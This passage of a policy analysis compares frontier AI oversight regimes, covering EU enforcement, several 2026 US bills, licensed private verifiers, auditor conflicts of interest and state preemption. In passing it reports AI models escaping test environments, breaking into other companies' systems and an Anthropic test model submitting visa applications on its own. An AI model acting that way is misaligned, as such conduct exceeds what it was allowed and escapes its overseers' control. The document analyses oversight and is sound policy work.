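- protect the model and the equipment that runs it against attack.

Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's ordinary paperwork, unless their models pose systemic risk. All four duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market when the duties began into compliance.

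The EU AI Act gives the Commission strong oversight powers but does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The Commission can act before a model causes harm, but usually only after the model has reached the market.

### What signing the Code of Practice gives a company

The requirement to "assess and reduce systemic risks" is vague, so the Commission had independent experts draw up a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that explains one way to comply. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

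A signatory writes a safety framework and sends a report on each new model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The signatory normally has to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found after a proper search. It must set in advance the level of risk it will accept, and go ahead only if the model stays within it.

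The Code is also stricter about incidents than the American state laws. A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It has ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious harm, including harm to property. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would be much more likely to have to be reported under the Code than under SB 53.

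Signing the Code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all of it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission has said it will focus on whether they keep their commitments. Companies that do not sign must prove that their own methods are adequate and should expect more requests for information. The Commission must also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

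None of this gives a developer immunity, and only compliance with formal European standards, once they exist, creates a legal presumption that it has met its duties. The Code also shares a weakness with SB 53, because the developer still proposes how much risk is acceptable. Unlike officials under SB 53, however, European officials can challenge that proposal and test the model themselves.

### One case, from first letter to fine

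Suppose a developer with worldwide turnover of €20 billion sells a model in Europe, and outside researchers find that it helps beginners break into hospital networks. The EU AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about such a risk. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer to try to settle the problem by talking.

If that fails, the Commission sends a formal request for documents. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the deadline, and the fine for a false or incomplete answer. The developer replies with its test results, which show that it never tried the attack on hospital software.

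The AI Office can now evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can hire independent experts and demand access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The case might end here if the developer offers to add safeguards and the Commission makes that promise binding.

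If the developer refuses, the Commission sends it preliminary findings and hears its reply. The Commission can then fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this developer, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million cap applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. The developer can appeal to the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

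Three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days of revenue. A developer that expected a model to bring in far more than that might choose to pay the fine rather than comply, and the article on fines has no daily penalty that grows until the company complies. The Commission could presumably open another case over continued refusal. Still, a €600 million fine is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation, ignoring the exchange rate, and few companies would want to keep selling a model that European customers knew the Commission had ordered off the market.

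The case would be harder if the model had never reached the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer might argue that an escaped model was still part of a laboratory test. The Commission could answer that a break-in at another company took place in real-world conditions. The argument may soon matter, because Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI.

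South Korea gave its regulator much lighter powers. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor safety incidents and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. A company that disobeys can be fined at most 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which a business with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about every minute. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The ministry can therefore learn a good deal about a developer that cooperates, but it has little besides bad publicity to put pressure on one that doesn't.

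### The SAFE AI Act: government testers inside the company

Two American proposals from December 2026 would go further than Europe by having models checked before deployment. The SAFE AI Act, the House discussion draft from Jacobs, Beyer and Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test each model before the company released it or began using it internally, according to Hashim and colleagues. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

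The sponsors had published an outline two weeks earlier. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Jacobs argues that companies now write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Under the outline, states could still adopt stronger protections.

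Testing models before developers use them internally addresses a gap left by checks at public release, which would have come too late to prevent the 2026 break-ins. A government evaluator on the premises could insist on a sealed network before the first test begins. This would also give officials influence over the company's research, since developers use each new model to help build the next one. A slow evaluator would delay both that research and the product's release.

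SAFE would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing and standards body, control how companies develop AI as well as decide whether a model is safe. CAISI could require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they put into development. It could also require a specified level of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which models improve their successors without people directing the work.

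Limits on resources would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities. For example, CAISI could let a developer triple the computing power it uses on its models each year and check the figure against the company's records. But if better methods also made each operation three times as productive, the developer's effective computing power would grow ninefold. A limit on capabilities would cover that improvement if officials could measure capabilities well, but the test methods for doing so are missing. The rule on human oversight may be the most practical of these tools, since an inspector can find out whether a person approved an experiment, though it is harder to tell whether that person understood it.

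The case for limiting the pace is that evaluation takes time. If a laboratory produces a much stronger model every few weeks, inspectors will still be testing the last one when the next arrives. The case against is that a limit deprives the public of the benefits of faster progress, including safety research, and does not bind developers abroad. Officials would also have to set the pace for a whole industry, which is a much larger power than refusing one product.

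Timing is SAFE's biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the Act would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in the first week of January 2027, most of the duties on developers would not begin until July 2028. An agency needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, but it could start requesting documents and making on-site visits in the meantime.

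### Schiff's MONITOR Act and the Senate draft

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organisations would test the models, as under the House FRONTIER Act, but a new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous ones, according to Hashim and colleagues.

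Licensing changes how regulatory delay affects developers. In Europe a model stays on sale while the Commission gathers evidence, so delay helps the developer. Delay hurts the developer and its customers under MONITOR, because a model stays off the market until someone approves it. Licensing is better for a model that might help make a biological weapon but worse for a routine update, so how well a licensing law works will depend heavily on which changes count as a new model.

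Other bills would give officials narrower powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the federal government act when a model already in use poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm, according to a supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Developers would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and keep forensic records, including model weights, for investigators. Anthropic's draft bill reserves intervention for risks of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

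Senators from both parties had been working on a different plan. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that they might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Days later, Stan (2026) relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* a Reuters account of talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would create a duty of care requiring developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

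The duty resembles the one California dropped after the SB 1047 veto, and it too would let officials object to a weak safety plan. But the senators had not settled how much power the government should have, and they disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Unlike the December bills, the draft would override state laws. The negotiators had published no text when Stan described the draft.

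| Law or proposal | Who evaluates | Standard | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer; the AI Office can run its own evaluation | Assess and reduce systemic risk; the Code offers one way to comply | European Commission |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Safety standards set by the government | Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Federal approval before release | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
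| Senate duty-of-care draft | Still in dispute | Design to prevent catastrophic risks | The federal government, subject to court challenge |

None of the American proposals is likely to pass in its present form before the current Congress ends in early January, when unpassed bills lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November and plan to require independent testing of advanced systems, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents six principles from Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, for dealing with catastrophic risks and other AI harms. However, President Trump could veto any of these bills, and has so far preferred voluntary promises.

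### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the president's preferred term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The two-page accord describes four layers of control that each company should have (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that the models do not hack other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that these controls work, and an independent committee of the board should oversee everyone involved.

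The accord's list of measures is sensible, and two of its layers go beyond what California requires. But the accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord says that Congress or an agency might eventually turn the measures into law.

Trump also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that its leaders told companies that delayed notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force will build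 a system for developers to report hacks and other problems, and has asked the president's science advisers to study AI risks. Its members did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting.

In early December the task force and the six signatories agreed that by 31 December each company should have an internal team to monitor model safety, an external auditor under contract and a public timetable for technical controls. By 31 January each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its independent board committee. The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

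Even so, the auditors could start a year before Illinois begins to require them, and a company that has made a public promise to the president may find it awkward to back out. State law could also make some of the promises enforceable by accident. If a large developer wrote its auditing commitment into its California framework and then broke it, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty. A cautious lawyer would advise leaving the accord's promises out of the framework.

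The administration has been more willing to intervene over individual models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) mentions an executive order from Trump on voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Representative Ted Lieu says the Commerce Department went further, using its export-control powers to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities (Office of Rep. Lieu). Export controls govern transfers to foreigners, but any service open to the whole internet has foreign users, so such a restriction can hold up a general release. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

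The United States has some power to block models under export-control law, without a law written for the purpose. This has let officials act quickly on a danger that Congress had not addressed. But export-control law was not written to judge whether a model is safe, and Congress has exempted most decisions under it from the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency in court. A developer also has good reason to treat a "voluntary" review as compulsory when the department conducting it can restrict the developer's product. Under a licensing statute, the developer would at least learn which test its model had failed, and could normally ask a judge whether officials had applied that test correctly.

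## The case for licensed private verifiers

A regulator that can block models needs good tests, and many of the tests for the most dangerous abilities do not exist yet. Supporters of licensed private verifiers think a government agency would be slow to invent them. They want the government to decide how safe a model must be, and private organisations to compete to find the best way to check.

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would license several private regulators and make each company buy oversight from one of them. The government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars, and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients failed to meet it. The private regulators would choose their own methods, so one that found a cheaper or more accurate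 test could win clients from the others. A government agency has no competitors and often needs a year or more to change a rule.

Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, praises the House's FRONTIER Act bill for setting one public standard without writing any testing method into law. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, likes the bill for much the same reason. It argues that a verifier can change its methods as models and best practices change, while technical standards set by statute would go out of date.

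Driverless cars suit this plan because they crash often enough for the government to compare one verifier's clients with another's. AI catastrophes are too rare for that comparison, so a law for frontier models has to rely on the verifiers' judgment, and the government needs another way to check whether that judgment is good.

### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to turn the idea into law. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026 with two more members from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules and license independent verification organisations (IVOs). It divides developers into three tiers, and developers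 in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Transparency report on each new or substantially modified model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Safety framework; registration; yearly compliance audit; regular summaries of risk from internal use |
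| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Continuing assessment by an IVO |

A developer moves up a tier only if it passes both the spending test and the revenue test. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the spending test as a way to spare smaller companies federal red tape, but a laboratory that sold nothing could spend $20 billion and stay in the lowest tier, with no auditor and no verifier. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligent system. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if better methods made a dangerous model possible with 10^25 operations, only Congress could extend the law to its developer.

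The bill improves on California's law by counting any loss of control of a frontier model, or any theft of its weights, as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. It would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in within 72 hours.

### The audit and the assessment

Each year, an auditor checks whether a large developer has substantially complied with its own framework. The rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the report closely follow those in Illinois. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no licence.

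The IVO assesses whether the framework itself is good enough. This addresses the main weakness of the state disclosure laws, which let a developer protect itself by promising little. An IVO could report that a vague promise of "appropriate safeguards" was inadequate. It would also examine the company's governance, monitoring and internal use of models.

Suppose an IVO reports on 1 March that a developer's test models could reach the open internet. The IVO must send the report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't suppress it. By 15 March the developer must say what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections. The IVO then has a week to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By 31 March the developer must send this opinion to the Under Secretary and publish the report, with redactions. The IVO must report at least every six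 months, and if it decides between reports that an earlier finding no longer holds, it has seven days to say so.

The bill leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on when the developer must take corrective action. The fines in this part of the bill, up to $1 million a day, apply to developers that shut out their verifier, miss a report or mislead the government. They probably would not apply to one that admitted the problem and did little about it.

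Verification would also start late. The licensing rules are due 180 days after enactment, and existing developers have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. If the bill became law in January 2027 and the first suitable licence were issued that October, an existing developer could wait until October 2028 to hire one.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO has to consider the likelihood and size of both.

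A model with expected benefits of $20 billion and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe has an expected loss of $5 billion, so it passes under the bill's definition. If a $200 million safeguard would halve the chance of catastrophe, it would prevent $2.5 billion of expected loss, and a developer that left it out would be negligent under Learned Hand's formula. The model would still pass without the safeguard, because the bill's definition compares total benefits with total risk and doesn't require further precautions that are worth their cost. This comparison also allows a model to be more dangerous the more useful it is.

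The bill calls for minimum requirements for assessments, so the Under Secretary could reduce this problem with a rule requiring IVOs to recommend every safeguard that costs less than the harm it would prevent. The model's benefits would still be hard to estimate. If they are actually $4 billion instead of $20 billion, the same model fails. The developer has the best forecasts of how people will use its model, but it also has a strong incentive to overestimate the benefits.

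### Referring a danger and losing a licence

An IVO must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of deciding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order. Because the deadline doesn't run from the first worrying result, an IVO that did not want to upset its client could delay reporting by continuing to investigate. It might lose its licence if the delay came to light.

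The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on any of six grounds. Four concern the IVO itself: its plan for assessing developers was misleading, it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, it lost its independence from the industry, or it broke its other obligations. A fifth applies when technology has made its methods obsolete, which would stop a verifier from relying on a test that no longer works.

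Under the sixth ground, an IVO loses its licence if models it verified fail to reach acceptable mitigation, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. The verifier therefore has a financial reason to give honest warnings, because they protect its licence.

That incentive depends on somebody noticing a bad assessment. If a lenient IVO had five clients, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, it could expect to work for about 200 years before a disaster exposed it. To catch the IVO sooner, the government would have to redo some of its work, and the bill lets the Under Secretary order a fresh assessment to check an IVO's findings. But checking takes much of the expertise that private verifiers are supposed to save the government from hiring. Redoing a sample of assessments would take less work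 than doing them all, so the scheme still saves effort, but less than its supporters suggest.

Revoking a licence may also be hard. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, four large firms audited most big American companies. When one of them, KPMG, admitted in 2005 to selling illegal tax shelters, prosecutors settled for $456 million instead of seeking a conviction, partly because a conviction might have left only three firms. If the United States had only two or three licensed IVOs, an official would have the same reason to hesitate before revoking a licence.

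### Trahan's December revision

Trahan released a revised bill in early December 2026. Like the July version, it relies on IVOs for testing and gives the government power to block dangerous models. The main change is that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three main bills in Congress because it contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the July version, is not formally on the new one, although Trahan says they are still talking. The revision may therefore have gained support among people who want to keep the state laws but lost its lead Republican.

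### The client chooses the auditor

Under the July bill, each very large developer would choose its own IVO and presumably pay it. Competition among verifiers is supposed to improve the tests, but it can also make them more lenient, because a verifier that finds too many problems may lose the client to a less strict competitor.

Credit ratings provide some evidence of this. Companies pay agencies to rate their bonds, and for years Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings became more generous and worse at predicting which companies would default.

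Financial auditing has the same arrangement and a longer history of reform. Before 2002, American accountants largely policed themselves, and a company's managers often chose the firm that checked their figures. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and its staff destroyed documents as investigators pursued the case. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

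Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The audited company still pays, but a committee of its independent directors now hires and supervises the auditor. The auditor may not sell most kinds of consulting to the same client, and the partner in charge of the audit must be replaced every five years. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can punish them.

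Inspection seems to have improved audits. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect local firms that audited US-listed companies, which let Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compare foreign auditors that faced inspection with those that did not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weak internal controls. Yet many audits remain poor. The board's inspectors found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors tend to pick riskier audits, so these rates overstate the problem across the industry.

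Changing who pays verifiers can make their reports more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported dirty plants as just within the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state's regulator on a two-year experiment. For a random group of plants, the regulator assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had some readings rechecked. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

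### How the July bill compares

| Source of pressure | Financial audits since 2002 | IVOs under the July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | Independent directors of the audited company | The developer |
| Other work for the client | The Act bans most consulting | Left to the Under Secretary's rules |
| Long relationships | The lead partner changes every five years | Left to the Under Secretary's rules |
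| Inspection of the assessor | PCAOB | Under Secretary, who can order repeat assessments |
| Suits over careless work | Investors can sue in some cases | Immunity, except for wilful misconduct that kills or seriously injures someone |

The bill is firmer about the compliance auditor, for whom it includes the same bans as Illinois on financial ties and on fees that depend on the result, than about the IVO. IVOs must be independent of the whole AI industry, which is a broader requirement than anything in Sarbanes-Oxley, but the bill leaves most of the detail to rules on conflicts of interest and funding. The Under Secretary could use those rules to copy the 2002 reforms or, if careless, could settle for disclosure forms.

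Irregular, an outside firm, built the test environment from which Anthropic's models escaped in the break-ins of 2026. If an IVO sold such environments to developers, it would have to assess its own product, much as accountants once audited financial systems they had designed. Sarbanes-Oxley bans accountants from doing that, and the Under Secretary should adopt the same rule for IVOs.

The immunity is harder to defend. If an IVO carelessly approves a model that later causes a catastrophe, the victims cannot recover their losses from the IVO. Even a claim of wilful misconduct needs clear and convincing evidence, and fails if the IVO acted consistently with its legal obligations. Supporters can reply that no small nonprofit could pay for a catastrophe, and that few organisations would apply for a licence if they faced that liability. The immunity also does not extend to developers. But capping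 an IVO's liability at, say, ten times its yearly fees would give it a financial reason to be careful without making the work uninsurable.

Congress could also follow Gujarat's example and have the Under Secretary assign IVOs and pay them from a levy on developers. The bill already charges developers a fee to run its registration system. This would remove the competition for clients among private regulators that Hadfield and Clark's plan relies on, but IVOs could instead compete for government assignments based on the accuracy of their past findings.

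### Independent experts with shares in the companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, tries to define what makes a good audit of a developer. Brundage, who once advised OpenAI on policy, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes such audits. The paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and observe a cooling-off period when they move between a developer and an auditing job. It also recommends that the industry explore ways of paying auditors that do not depend on the company under audit.

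They also identify a conflict of interest specific to AI. Many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them have worked for the developers and still hold equity in them. A former employee with $5 million of a developer's shares could lose far more from a damning report than an auditor earns from writing one. A strict ban on holdings would exclude much of the available talent, and many employees of private companies cannot sell their shares freely. Barring auditors from assessing any company in which they hold shares would be easier to apply, but shares in a competitor also create a conflict, because a harsh report might raise the value of those shares.

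In the report, Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence they justify. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, which is roughly the best outside evaluators have done so far. The second level covers the whole company and uses more confidential information. The fourth requires continuous checks that should hold up even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. They recommend the first level as a starting point for frontier developers generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

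A reader of an audit report needs to know which level the audit reached. Auditors who spent three weeks testing a model through the same interface customers use cannot say whether the company hid a bad result. The July bill requires an IVO to describe its methods and any limits on its access, but not to state a level. Nat Purser, AVERI's US policy director, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, but wanted improvements to the text.

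### Assessors already inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some developers have given outside evaluators access without a law requiring it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

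OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

These arrangements go further than most of what the law requires today. They began within months of the summer's break-ins, far sooner than any IVO could have started work. Because METR works with both companies, it may also be able to notice when one skips a precaution that the other takes.

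Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot dismiss them. A developer can decline to renew a voluntary agreement, or agree to a scope that leaves out the riskiest project. Redactions would also work differently under the July bill. A developer could remove trade secrets and security details from the published version of the IVO's report, but the Under Secretary would already have the original and could review a redaction that looked too broad.

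Some current assessors would also probably struggle to get a licence. In 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. The bill requires independence from the whole industry, so a strict reading would bar Goodfire even from assessing OpenAI, which it has no obvious reason to treat leniently. That reading would disqualify some of the few organisations able to do the work.

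### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, citing a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what OpenAI said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

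The public accounts do not show who is right. A developer has good reason to control what information leaves the company, since a careless message could expose a customer's data or a security flaw. But outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them where the problems are. Staff who have seen three colleagues dismissed may tell METR less, even if OpenAI's account is correct.

The July bill would give an IVO a right of access to a developer's personnel, so the company could not refuse an interview. But the bill would not protect an employee who volunteered something damaging. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, notes that an earlier draft included whistleblower protections. It adds that employees could still report an incident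 through the channel open to the public, but might lose their jobs for it. California's whistleblower section does not cover talking to outside evaluators either.

Congress could fix this with a short clause letting employees tell a licensed verifier anything relevant to its assessment and barring the developer from punishing them for it. The bill already lets developers impose confidentiality requirements on IVOs, which would give their secrets some protection.

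## Whether states or the national government should be in charge

States have passed all the American laws written specifically for frontier developers, while the plans to license verifiers or block dangerous models are still in Congress. If Congress passes one of those plans, it will also have to decide whether the state laws stay in force.

Supporters of a single national rule point out that a developer trains one model and offers it everywhere, so a California rule affects what Texans can use, although they have no vote there. According to Biometric Update, the White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, and says states should not regulate it. Federal officials can also see classified intelligence about weapons programmes and foreign hackers, which most state officials cannot. In *The Good, the Bad,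 and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) draws on experience with other digital technologies to argue that differing state rules are costly and confusing.

People who want to keep the state laws reply that no federal law exists yet to replace them. They also want states to test rules before the whole country adopts them, and to serve as a backup if a federal agency is weak or captured by the companies it regulates.

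### Floors, ceilings and banned subjects

Suppose Congress requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. If the rule is a floor, a state may demand a report within 24 hours. If it is a ceiling, a state may enforce its own 72-hour rule but may not set a shorter deadline. Congress can also forbid states to make any rules about incident reports.

The SAFE AI Act would set minimum requirements that states could add to. Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, says it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Federal law on medical devices, by contrast, bars state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 discussion draft that became the FRONTIER Act, would have barred one category of state laws, those "specifically regulating the development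 of" any AI model, and defined development as what a developer does before deployment, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

Whether a federal rule sets a floor or a ceiling for state law matters most when the rule is weak, because states can add stricter requirements only if it is a floor.

### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The July bill narrowed the ban to three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reports to government. Under Section 9, no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). The office's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the section targets.

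| State provision | Subject in section 9 | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks and transparency reports (all three states) | Disclosure | Falls |
| Summaries of risk from internal use (all three) | Disclosure | Falls |
| Incident reports (all three) | Incident reporting | Falls |
| Yearly audit (Illinois) | Auditing | Falls |
| Developer registration (New York) | Verification, which includes some registration rules | Probably falls |
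| Duty to follow one's own framework (all three) | None clearly | Uncertain |
| Whistleblower protection (California, Illinois) | None | Probably survives |

Lawyers could argue for years over the meaning of "new". If it means later than the federal law, all three statutes survive, which is clearly not what the sponsors want. If it means additional to the federal duties, section 9 only stops states from going beyond those duties, and a state could still enforce any duty that matches a federal one. If the word adds nothing, states can no longer regulate the three subjects at all. The sponsors' summary supports the last reading, but judges start with the text, and Congress does not vote on summaries.

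General laws that do not target AI developers would still apply, so a company that a model hacked could sue for negligence. States could also apply consumer protection, civil rights, criminal and privacy laws to organisations that deploy AI, protect children from it, and decide how their agencies buy it. The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October could probably continue, because they rely on state laws against unfair and deceptive practices (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*).

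Oddly, the three subjects do not include a duty of reasonable care or a ban on releasing dangerous models. A state might lose its disclosure law and still be free to pass a law like the vetoed SB 1047. Section 9 does not clearly forbid such a law, though the state could not order outside audits to check compliance, and developers would argue that the law conflicts with the federal scheme.

In some areas, section 9 of the bill takes away state powers without putting a federal duty in their place. The bill would not require a safety framework from a laboratory with no revenue, and no state could require one either. States could not require incident reports for any AI model, but the federal duty to report covers only frontier models. Section 9 also has no delayed start, so California could lose its law months before the Under Secretary finished writing the minimum requirements for federal frameworks.

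In return, state attorneys general could opt in to enforce the federal duties. Under the bill's rules on verification, a state may not sue over a violation if the US Attorney General has already done so. If the US Attorney General sues later, the state's case pauses, and it resumes only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. States could therefore act when the federal government did not, but an administration friendly to a developer could file a mild case and settle it, which would probably shut the states out.

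### From a moratorium to a floor

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years, without creating any federal safety rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. An attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill failed that winter.

President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, since a president cannot override state laws by order. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. It gave the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission 90 days to act, but they had not made their announcements when the deadline passed, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly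 Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026).

The most obvious legal argument against SB 53, that it is invalid because it affects companies in other states, is weak. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban pork from pigs kept in small pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. A free speech claim may be stronger. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated content, and SB 53 also makes companies publish statements they might prefer not to make.

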